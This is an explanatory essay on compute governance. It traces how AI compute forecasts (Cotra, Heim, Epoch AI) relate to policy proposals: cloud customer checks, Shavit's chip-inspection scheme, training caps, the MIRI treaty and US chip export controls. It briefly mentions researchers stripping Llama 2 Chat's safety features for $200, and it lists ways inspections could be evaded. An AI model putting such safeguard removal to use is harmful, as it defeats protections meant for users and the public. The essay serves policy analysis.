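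*Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) began by updating the trend in training compute. Using 45 AI systems released between 2012 and mid-2021, Heim and his collaborators found that training compute doubled every 6.2 months, compared with every 3.4 months in the 2018 analysis. When a reader asked why the figures differed, Heim replied that it was hard to say, but he suspected a mixture of different rules for choosing systems and a real slowdown. A few months after this estimate, he and Sevilla published a larger study that put the doubling time at 5.7 months.

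In the second part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim called Cotra's report the most detailed work on AI timelines he knew of and diagrammed how the parts of its model fit together. He then examined the price of hardware, which Cotra had called perhaps the least informed part of her forecast.

She expected the gains to level off after a millionfold improvement by 2100. Heim set out how she thought prices could improve about 144-fold in the first 20 years or so. More efficient transistors would give a factor of 3, and chips designed specifically for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from three doublings, as companies spread their research costs over more years, replaced chips less often and made them in larger numbers.

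On this argument, a dollar buys more compute, at least for a while, whether or not engineers keep finding better chip designs. If they do, chips get faster. If they run out of ideas, each design stays current for longer, so its development cost is spread over more chips and chips get cheaper.

Heim also borrowed a point about specialisation from Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. Demand for AI is high enough that companies will design chips for it, so AI will move in a "fast lane" while tasks with less demand stay on general-purpose processors. Bitcoin mining had already moved to specialised chips, and nobody could mine profitably on ordinary ones. AI had not gone as far, because its workloads varied more. Because of this specialisation, Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, was a poor guide to how fast compute for AI would grow.

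He turned to policy in the third part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, *Compute governance and conclusions*, posted on 14 October 2021. Its governance section listed three features that might make compute easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. First, large computers take up physical space, which makes them easier to track than software, and a few cloud companies own much of the equipment. Second, they use huge amounts of energy, and water for cooling. Third, the supply chain for their chips is highly concentrated. He credited this list to a set of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier and to Khan's 2021 study of the semiconductor supply chain. He did not cite Cotra here.

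Heim had also noticed that people in AI governance disagreed about most intermediate goals but broadly agreed on restricting access to compute for "less cautious actors", though they had not settled on how to do it. In a footnote he called it reasonable and somewhat likely that governments would tighten export restrictions on AI hardware in the coming decades, and might even legally classify the hardware as a weapon. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips a year later.

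Heim needed both Cotra's work and Khan's because they answered different questions. A forecaster needs to be able to measure compute, but a regulator also needs to be able to keep someone from getting it. If every country could make advanced chips cheaply, Cotra could have written much the same report, and her dates might even have been earlier, but regulators would have had almost no way to use compute to control AI. Her biological anchors don't show that compute is controllable. Khan's work shows that it is, up to a point, but gives no reason to think that a large training run might transform the world.

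Heim wrote in his summary that the "quantifiable nature of compute" made it attractive both for forecasting and for developing AI safely. That sentence is probably the best evidence in any of these papers that ideas passed from forecasting into governance. But it supports only a limited claim, because Heim used Cotra's model to explain why compute mattered and other people's work to argue that governments could control it. When he thanked his mentors, he credited Andregg's thoughts on AI hardware with making him reconsider his research interests.

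Heim's reading list also separates governance from forecasting. It opens with the possibility of transformative AI this century and the risk to humanity, which is Cotra's subject. But governance has its own section of recommended arguments, and Cotra's report comes later, under forecasting. The list is weak evidence of how Heim came to hold his view, but it suggests that by 2023 he thought a newcomer could understand the case for compute governance without the forecast.

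### Epoch AI and the supply of numbers

Heim found very little published research on trends in compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and attributed this to a shortage of data. Developers rarely reported how much compute they used to train a model or how much they spent. Heim had already compiled a public dataset of AI systems with Sevilla and three others in June 2021. The dataset contributed to the 2022 study of compute trends by several people who later founded Epoch AI.

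Epoch AI's early publications covered the quantities that Cotra had to guess. In 2022 its researchers estimated how fast the price of graphics chips was falling and how fast algorithms were improving, and tried to project how long the growth in training compute could last. In 2023 Ben Cottier estimated how fast the cost of the largest training runs was rising. These three estimates correspond closely to the three trends in Cotra's model.

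Epoch AI also helped explain Cotra's report through *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide by Anson Ho. The guide presents Cotra's method as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which gives forecasters something concrete to work with. Cotra and Sevilla gave detailed comments on the guide, and Acharya, who had mentored Heim, made suggestions.

Cotra's report is more closely connected to Epoch AI than to any policy paper of the period. Epoch AI's researchers knew the report's model, discussed it with Cotra and measured its inputs. This doesn't show that Epoch AI exists because of the report, since Amodei and Hernandez had already made the growth of training compute a topic of study in 2018, and Sevilla's dataset had many uses besides forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. But policy writers soon began to cite Epoch AI's numbers, and in this way a question that forecasters had asked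 reached people who may never have read a forecast.

### The evidence to the British review

In June 2022 the British government opened the *Future of Compute Review*, an inquiry into the country's need for computing power. Its call for evidence was an early chance to put these arguments to officials.

One submission came from Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with two Cambridge researchers, Shahar Avin and Katherine Collins, and two employees of the AI company Anthropic, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller. In *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) first asked for more compute for academics. They argued that whoever has large amounts of compute decides what AI researchers work on, and that universities had far less of it than companies. They said that with more compute, academics could examine commercial models and work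 on safety.

*Future of compute review* also asked the government to monitor and govern how developers used compute. It called compute a "strategic leverage point" because a government could use it to locate potentially risky projects and to intervene in them. It argued that compute was easier to monitor than data, algorithms or talent because it was relatively easy to quantify and its supply and use were highly centralised. It proposed tiers of oversight that became stricter as the amount of compute rose, and presented this as a way to regulate without discouraging innovation.

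Whittlestone and colleagues also claimed that progress driven by large amounts of compute was more likely to have systemic, high-stakes effects that were hard to anticipate, so governments had to prepare in advance. Cotra's readers would have recognised this concern, but the argument doesn't depend on her anchors or dates, and someone who expected transformative AI in 2100 could accept it.

On 5 August 2022, Heim and Anderljung submitted *Future of Compute Review*, a response for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford nonprofit. They argued that AI models tend to perform better with more training compute, and that better models have more uses and so more potential for both benefit and harm. Compute could therefore serve as a proxy for a system's potential impact, and over the coming decades it might help the government decide how heavily to regulate that system.

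They cited Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues on the link between compute and performance, and used the study by Sevilla and colleagues to report a 55 million-fold increase in training compute over 12 years. The fastest supercomputers had improved only 245-fold in the same period, so most of the growth came from developers buying or renting more specialised chips and using them for longer. They took one figure from Epoch AI, that the performance a buyer gets per dollar from graphics chips doubles every 2.5 years. Cotra had assumed the same rate, but they did not cite her report. They also expected the growth in spending to run into economic limits soon, which suggests they were not relying on a long extrapolation.

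The step from performance to harm is the least well supported. Heim and Anderljung's example of misuse was a drug-discovery system whose developers had set it to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed several that were predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. They gave no training compute for this system. They used it to argue that developers should keep dangerous models on their own servers and let outsiders use them only through a monitored interface, which would make sense for a small model too.

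### How strong are the links?

A paper has a strong link to Cotra's report if its author cites the report and works with its model. The link is weaker if the two authors only share colleagues or funders, because people who know each other can still reach an idea separately. It is very weak if they share only the premise that compute drives capability, since many people believed this by 2020. The table lists the documents from the strongest link to the weakest.

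| Work | Date | Link to Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|
| Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute*, part 2 | 2021 | Uses the report: analyses its model in detail |
| Epoch AI's guide and trend studies | 2022 onwards | Uses the report: explains the model and measures its inputs |
| Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute*, part 3 | October 2021 | Shared people: same author as part 2, but the governance argument relies on other work |
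| Heim and Anderljung | August 2022 | Shared people: cites trend studies and scaling laws, not the report |
| Whittlestone and colleagues | 2022 | Shared people at one remove, and the premise |
| Khan and Buchanan | 2019 to 2020 | Shared funder and the premise; both came out before the report |
| Hwang | March 2018 | The premise only; came out before the report |

Open Philanthropy, the shared funder, employed Cotra and provided CSET's founding grant. The grant and CSET's opening both came before Cotra did most of her writing, so her report cannot have prompted them. People at Open Philanthropy thought both AI forecasting and security research on new technology were worth funding, but the grant is not evidence that they gave Khan his conclusions about photolithography. He supported those conclusions with facts about the chip industry that anyone could check.

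The overlap in people matters more. Acharya advised Heim and commented on Epoch AI's guide to the report. Anderljung discussed ideas with Heim before they wrote to the British government together. Clark and Mueller worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been one of Cotra's two technical advisers. In a circle this small, an idea can spread through conversation without being cited.

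That makes a missing citation hard to interpret. Heim knew Cotra's report well when he wrote to the British review, but he and Anderljung did not cite it in any of their 32 footnotes. Perhaps they did not need it, or they may have judged that a speculative forecast about brains and evolution would not persuade civil servants, and preferred published measurements. Either way, their argument to the government does not depend on the report, and officials could have accepted it without hearing of Cotra.

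### Other reasons compute appealed

The concentration of the chip industry appears in more of these papers than any other reason for governing AI through chips. Hwang and Khan relied on it before Cotra's report, and Heim and Whittlestone's group did so afterwards. Heim still used it in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), where he said that chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. Concentration explains why someone who already wanted to govern AI would choose chips, but the authors had different reasons for wanting to govern it.

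The CSET authors focused on compute largely because of China. Chips that help an army or an intelligence service are worth restricting even if AI never becomes transformative, so Khan's case would hold even if every forecast in Cotra's report were wrong. Rivalry with China and fear of transformative AI also lead to different rules. Rules aimed at China depend on who is buying the chips, while rules aimed at very large training runs depend on how much compute a project uses, whichever country it is in. The tiers in the British submissions are rules of the second kind.

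Scaling laws gave the second kind of official a reason to care about the quantity of compute. Cotra used the work of Kaplan and colleagues on these laws to estimate how much training data a transformative model would need, and two years later Heim and Anderljung cited the same work to link compute with performance. Because the two papers share this source, Cotra's can easily look like the origin of the later one even if it was not.

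Interest in compute did not depend on believing that it would keep driving progress. CSET, the institution that did most to promote chip controls, also published one of the period's more sceptical papers on the trend behind compute forecasting. In that 2022 paper, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser examined the 3.4-month doubling that Amodei and Hernandez had reported. According to CSET's summary, they found it unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They expected that the next decade of AI could not rely on more computing power alone. Heim objected that their doubling time was out of date and that they had assumed constant computing costs.

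Compute also appealed because people could measure it. Heim and Anderljung pointed out that data matters too, but that nobody had agreed on how to measure its quality, which left compute as the input a regulator could quantify. Cotra had chosen compute for a similar reason, as had Amodei and Hernandez before her. Forecasters and policy writers share this reason more clearly than any other, though each group had practical grounds to arrive at it independently.

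Developers can count the compute they use much more easily than outsiders can. Heim had complained in 2021 that total training compute was "rarely published", and his dataset covered only 57 systems over more than six decades. The UK government's review, published in March 2023, recommended a national computing resource for AI researchers but did not take up the proposals for oversight. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and Anderljung, joined by Girish Sastry of OpenAI, called this a missed opportunity. They repeated the proposal for tiers and asked the government to make companies report large training runs, and possibly to require licences for them later. Reporting would have given officials the numbers that researchers had been trying to estimate from outside. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., 2024), whose corresponding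 authors were Sastry, Heim and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, later set out the fuller case for governing AI through compute.

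## 2021 to 2025: the case for governing AI through compute

In early 2024 the case for governing AI through compute was still spread across fellowship essays, think-tank briefs and submissions to the British government. That February, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI gathered it into one long paper. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, did not recommend particular policies, and they disagreed about which of the ones they described would be desirable. Their central claim was that compute gives governments a better hold on AI than data, algorithms or researchers do. The argument runs roughly like this:

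1. The most capable general-purpose models, which are the likeliest to bring new dangers, come from the largest training runs.
2. Governments cannot prevent the worst harms by regulating only how people use finished models, so they need some control over development as well.
3. Of everything that goes into development, compute is the easiest to govern. It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few companies control its supply.
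4. Governments can therefore use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to, and to enforce rules.

Governments usually regulate how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues thought this would fail for the most dangerous models because a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so someone who steals or downloads it can use it out of sight. A single use might be enough to cause serious harm, for instance if a model designs a dangerous virus and someone publishes the design. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by controlling some of the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

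### Why compute is easier to govern

Compute is detectable because large clusters take up space and use a lot of energy, as Heim had noted in 2021. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world drew over 100 megawatts in 2023. An operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside a factory complex, and finding one does not reveal whether anyone is training a model there.

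Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but nobody can cut off the readers of a published method. For example, the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to others, while any number of people can use the same dataset at once.

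Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Researchers' talent is much harder to measure. A government comparing the staff of two laboratories would have to use something like citation counts, which favour older researchers and vary between fields.

The chip supply was concentrated because Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. This concentration also determines which governments can act. The US government can give orders to Nvidia and Amazon, but a country without a chip designer or a large cloud company controls only the chips inside its borders.

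Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so rules could cover them without affecting phones and laptops.

### What governments could do with it

Visibility means knowing who develops and runs advanced AI. The American executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. Sastry and colleagues also discussed an international registry in which manufacturers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip, so that auditors could find out who was responsible for a missing one.

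Allocation means directing chips towards some people and projects and away from others. Governments already do this when they give academics time on public supercomputers. A more ambitious idea is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most new high-end chips at market prices and decide how quickly to release them. If the reserve's managers thought AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, they might fill half of each order and delay the rest by at least six months. The paper noted that society rarely trusts policymakers with the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

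Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations, and chips could do some of this themselves. A chip could exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of other chips and only slowly with any others, which would stop its owner from combining thousands of them for one training run. It could also work only while it held a digital licence that a regulator had to renew. For the riskiest runs, several parties might have to approve the job cryptographically before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The paper called these mechanisms highly speculative and did not claim that anyone could yet build them securely.

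### The part that depends on a forecast

Most of this argument depends on facts about chips and the companies that make them, but the claim that the largest training runs matter most is partly a forecast. The most capable models so far have used the most compute, and a government writing rules today also needs this to stay true.

Sastry and colleagues supported the claim with scaling laws, the growth of training compute, and *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that simple methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. Sastry and colleagues cited Cotra's 2020 report, along with two later models, to illustrate how officials with data on compute could forecast what AI would be able to do. In that passage, forecasting is a benefit of compute governance, and the case for governing compute does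 not depend on it.

If the claim fails and developers learn to train dangerous models with modest amounts of compute, rules that apply only above a certain size of training run would not cover those models and would burden harmless ones. Chips designed not to work in large clusters would not help either. Officials would also lose their early warning, because they could no longer identify a worrying project by its size before the model existed.

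Other parts of the argument would still hold. Running models takes a great deal of compute in total, and Nvidia had estimated that 80% to 90% of machine-learning work was running models rather than training them. A registry of chips would therefore show who could run millions of copies of a model. Subsidised compute would still help academics, and withholding chips from a rival country would limit how widely it could use AI.

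Advocates of compute governance expected training to become cheaper, but they distinguished between matching an existing model and leading the field. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls every year, while the compute needed to lead the field had kept rising. A government that monitored the largest training runs would see new abilities first and have some time before cheaper versions spread. It could use that time, and the chips it controlled, to develop defences such as AI for cybersecurity. This argument holds as long as larger runs keep producing better models, so it relies on the same forecast.

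### Limits and dangers the authors listed

Compute governance would not cover some dangers even if the forecast held. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Rules strict enough to cover a harmful model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Developers can also change a model cheaply after training. Researchers used $200 and one graphics chip to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model that anyone could download. Buyers can smuggle chips, and a country that loses access to them has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave other governments with less to control.

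The paper treated the dangers of compute governance just as seriously. Records of who is computing what could expose private information and trade secrets, and government records of every lab's largest runs would attract spies. Companies might use the rules to keep out competitors, and authoritarian governments might use them to tighten their grip. In a summary of the paper, Heim and colleagues wrote that "some things are better ungoverned". They also warned readers that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and said it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

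The paper's proposed safeguards address these worries. Governments should exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, collect as little information as possible, and review their thresholds at least once a year. They should reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and the law should provide protections such as public consultation on new rules.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

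Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are a natural place to look for large training runs. Under "know your customer" checks like those required of banks, a cloud company that rented out enough chips for a frontier run would have to confirm the customer's identity and report the job. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told the Commerce Department to require such checks for foreign customers who bought enough compute for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

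Sastry and colleagues argued that this would hardly affect ordinary people, because renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. Under their assumptions of 30% chip utilisation and about $5.60 an hour for an H100, a run the size of GPT-4's, about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, would cost roughly $100 million and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP about $500 million, so only large companies would be buying in either case.

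Cloud companies already have most of the information these checks need. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know which chips a customer used and for how long, and they also know how the chips were connected. Internet traffic can help distinguish training from public use, because a cluster serving a model to the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a cluster training a model mostly reads data stored nearby. The company can learn all this without seeing the customer's code or data.

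The checks have gaps. A customer could rent from several companies under different names, so that each saw only part of the run, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report it. Cloud companies also make money from every customer they accept, so Sastry and colleagues preferred that regulators set the conditions and the companies apply them. For example, a developer might have to hand over audit results before a large deployment.

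### Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs

Rival governments can't fine each other for false reports the way a regulator can fine a cloud company, so they would need evidence they could check for themselves. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to provide it, modeled on the international inspections that verify countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

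His scheme starts with records that the chips keep. During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters, or weights, in its memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy those weights to the owner's storage, and compute from them a hash, a short code that no other set of weights could realistically produce. The chip would either store the hash where the owner could not change it or sign it and send it to a trusted server. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

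The owner would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, including the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model from various stages. These almost exactly determine the weights at any moment, so a transcript that leads to the weights on a chip is strong evidence of what the chip was doing.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random and match each one's serial number to an international directory of owners to check that the owner had not secretly sold it. They would also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip could probably defeat its security, but most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see.

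Next they would test the transcripts. Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so they would redo the training between only a few pairs of neighbouring saved copies and check whether the result was close to the second copy. They would do this on a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connections, to keep the owner's data secret. If the transcript passed, they could use it to check whatever the rules covered, such as the total FLOP, the kind of training data or the model's scores on agreed tests.

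Inspectors need only a small sample because one incriminating chip is enough. Suppose an owner has $C$ chips, each performing $a$ FLOP a day. A run of $H$ FLOP that lasts $T$ days needs at least $H/(aT)$ of them, so a randomly chosen chip has a probability of at least $H/(aTC)$ of having taken part. If chips save their weights $f$ times a day on average and inspectors come every $T_m$ days, the probability that a chip has saved something since the last visit is $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. Each inspection therefore exposes the run with probability

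$$q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)$$

and the probability that $n$ inspections all miss it is $(1-q)^n$.

An owner with 100,000 H100s who spreads a run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP over a year uses about 4,000 of them, or 4%. If chips save their weights every ten days on average and inspectors come monthly, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding evidence of the run, so $q$, the chance that a randomly inspected chip holds such evidence, is about 3.8%. Inspecting five chips a month, or sixty over the year, then gives about a 90% chance of catching the run. The owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspections continue throughout the run.

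| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 82 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla method, 280 billion parameters (projected) | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 314 | 771 |
| Chinchilla method, 1 trillion parameters (projected) | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 4,030 | 60 |

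Shavit assumed that chips run at full speed, which makes the inspectors' job look harder than it is. At the 41% utilisation that Meta measured on its H100s, the largest run in the table would occupy about 10,000 chips, and 23 inspections would be enough. But the method quickly becomes impractical for smaller runs. According to the table, inspectors would need about one visit a year for every four chips to catch a run the size of GPT-3's.

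He estimated that catching a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP among 10 million future chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

He acknowledged several unsolved problems. Nobody had a provably secure way to test transcripts, and researchers had already fooled the method he built on. A cheating government would have advantages over those researchers, since it would know the real transcript and might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Some chips would have to be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling, which their software cannot reliably distinguish from training. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

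The scheme covers only training, and once someone has trained an illegal model, people can copy it without leaving a trace. Shavit also wrote that the scheme's usefulness depends on the most advanced models continuing to require large-scale training, and that experts disagreed intensely about whether they would.

### Why a compute cap depends on a forecast

The simplest rule inspectors could enforce is a compute cap, a limit on the FLOP used in any training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the mechanisms for such a cap as a "Compute Pause Button". Governments could restrict access to chips through licences and export controls, or require authorisation before a large cluster could exceed the limit. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would set a global cap and have its members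 meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

They would need the reviews because a fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose governments ban runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP because a model trained with that much compute today is as capable as they are willing to allow. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after three years a developer can match that model with only

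$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The original run would use 30,000 H100s for a little over three months, while the matching run would need only about 1,100 for the same time. A developer who uses all the compute the original cap allows would get a model with 27 times the effective compute.

To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. To write a schedule into the treaty, they would have to predict that rate. Under the range that Ho's team estimated for past progress, a run of between $4 \times 10^{23}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would match the original cap's capability after three years. Under Cotra's 2020 assumption that the compute needed halves every two to three years, the matching run would be between $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If efficiency actually tripled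 each year, negotiators who relied on her assumption would have set the cap about ten times too high.

A forecast that is wrong by a few years is still useful for general planning, but a legal cap based on it will be wrong too. Annual reviews reduce the problem because officials need to look only a year ahead, though they still have to measure how much algorithms have improved. A cap on single training runs also does not limit the compute a company uses for research experiments, which are one way it finds better algorithms.

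### The treaty proposed by MIRI researchers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed one of the strictest caps on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

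They chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high could be disastrous. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$).

Random inspections would not be enough at these limits, because on Shavit's assumptions, catching runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 2.3 million a year. Scher and colleagues would instead move AI chips into monitored facilities and, at first, give inspectors constant access. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Meta achieved, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and almost five years for $10^{24}$, so a group that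 obeyed the chip limit could not quickly break the ban on training.

Their treaty would also deal with the falling cap more directly than a yearly review would. It would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development, including work on better training algorithms, and research that could undermine the monitoring. This would slow the progress that loosens the cap, but governments would also be regulating what people may study. Sastry and colleagues had written that civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control researchers, which was one reason compute seemed easier to govern than talent. If a strict cap also needs limits on research, compute loses some of that advantage.

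### Objections to caps

Someone might train a model in secret. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked which parts would fail first as the cap fell. They thought governments could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, but that finding chips already hidden would become intractable. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They would detect the 30,000 chips in the cap example but might miss the 1,100 that could do the same job three years later.

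Many AI chips could already be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner. Building permits, spies and whistleblowers might reveal some of them, though smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

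They propose controlling production. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments could track every new chip from the factory. They would then have to find the older chips only once, when the agreement began. This is a strong reason to start early, since every untracked chip sold before then adds to the number to be found. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether countries would accept the inspections.

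Governments and companies also have secrets they would not want inspectors to see. Shavit proposed showing inspectors hashes instead of weights, testing the transcripts on a neutral cluster, and taking chips to a neutral site if an owner did not want inspectors in its data centre. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem, and engineers have built equipment that can confirm a warhead is what its owner claims without revealing its design. Scher and colleagues still counted leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty.

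A cap is also useless against countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, others would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect that the two countries together could bring in nearly everyone else by offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning holdouts. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. The inspection schemes can't create it, because Shavit's design works only while the inspected countries keep consenting.

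The hardest objection is that a cap would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of the council running the cap. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the risk is smaller than on the present course. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but Sastry and colleagues noted that it would also give each of them a veto over technical progress.

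Shavit had argued that his system limited the scope for abuse because it could not reach small-scale training or personal computers. That protection weakens as the cap falls. Sastry's group could say that customer checks at $10^{26}$ FLOP would affect only people spending $100 million or more, but the MIRI limit of 16 chips would apply to any start-up or university laboratory with $500,000 of hardware.

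## 2022 to 2026: chip export controls and the forecasts behind them

An international cap on training runs works only while the countries it limits accept inspection, but a government can restrict chip sales without its rival's consent, as long as the chipmakers have to obey it. The United States restricted chip sales to China on 7 October 2022.

In 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which required a licence to sell advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials would normally refuse one. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American software or technology, including those TSMC made in Taiwan. Other parts covered chipmaking equipment and Americans who helped Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Khan and his colleagues at CSET had recommended controls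 at these points in the supply chain since 2019.

BIS had already restricted sales to particular Chinese buyers, including supercomputing centres that it believed were working on nuclear weapons. It now extended the restrictions to the whole country because China was deliberately merging civilian and military research, so a seller could rarely tell where a chip would end up.

### Weapons, supercomputers and "as large of a lead as possible"

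BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning, and improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for such uses, and noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. These reasons do not depend on how many FLOP it takes to train a model or when a transformative model might arrive.

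The rule's definition of a supercomputer fits this emphasis. It covers any system that can perform 100 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ FLOP) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a 20 by 15 metre hall with a 4 metre ceiling. Roughly 10,000 A100 chips would qualify. Engineers need this precision to simulate a nuclear explosion, while AI developers mostly train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials concerned mainly with the size of training runs would probably have chosen a different measure.

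Three weeks before the rule, the White House had announced a more ambitious goal for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones. He also argued that export controls could wear down an adversary, and said that controls on Russia earlier that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

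Sullivan credited better computing hardware, algorithms and large datasets with new discoveries in almost every field of science. These are the three inputs in Buchanan's AI triad. Buchanan was working in the White House by then, but the list was already commonplace, so the overlap is only weak evidence of his influence. Sullivan did not mention training runs, and someone concerned only about missiles could have made the same argument for a large lead. Buchanan's recollection of his own views suggests that officials may have held stronger views about compute than they published.

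### How a chip is caught

The chip test is closer to AI than the official reasons are. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, a product that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{speed in trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers gives roughly the same result whichever format the maker advertises. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the number of bits gives 4,800 in both cases, which was the limit in 2022. If the formats give different results, the highest counts.

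In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This speed matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which constantly send each other partial results. A fast chip with slow links is still useful, but it spends more time waiting for data.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $312 \times 16 = 4{,}992$, only 4% above the limit. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. These figures are so close to the limits that officials probably chose the limits to cover this chip, rather than deriving them from a level of AI capability they wanted to prevent.

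Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same to the faster H100 and called the result the H800. Both kept their full processing speed and could be exported without a licence.

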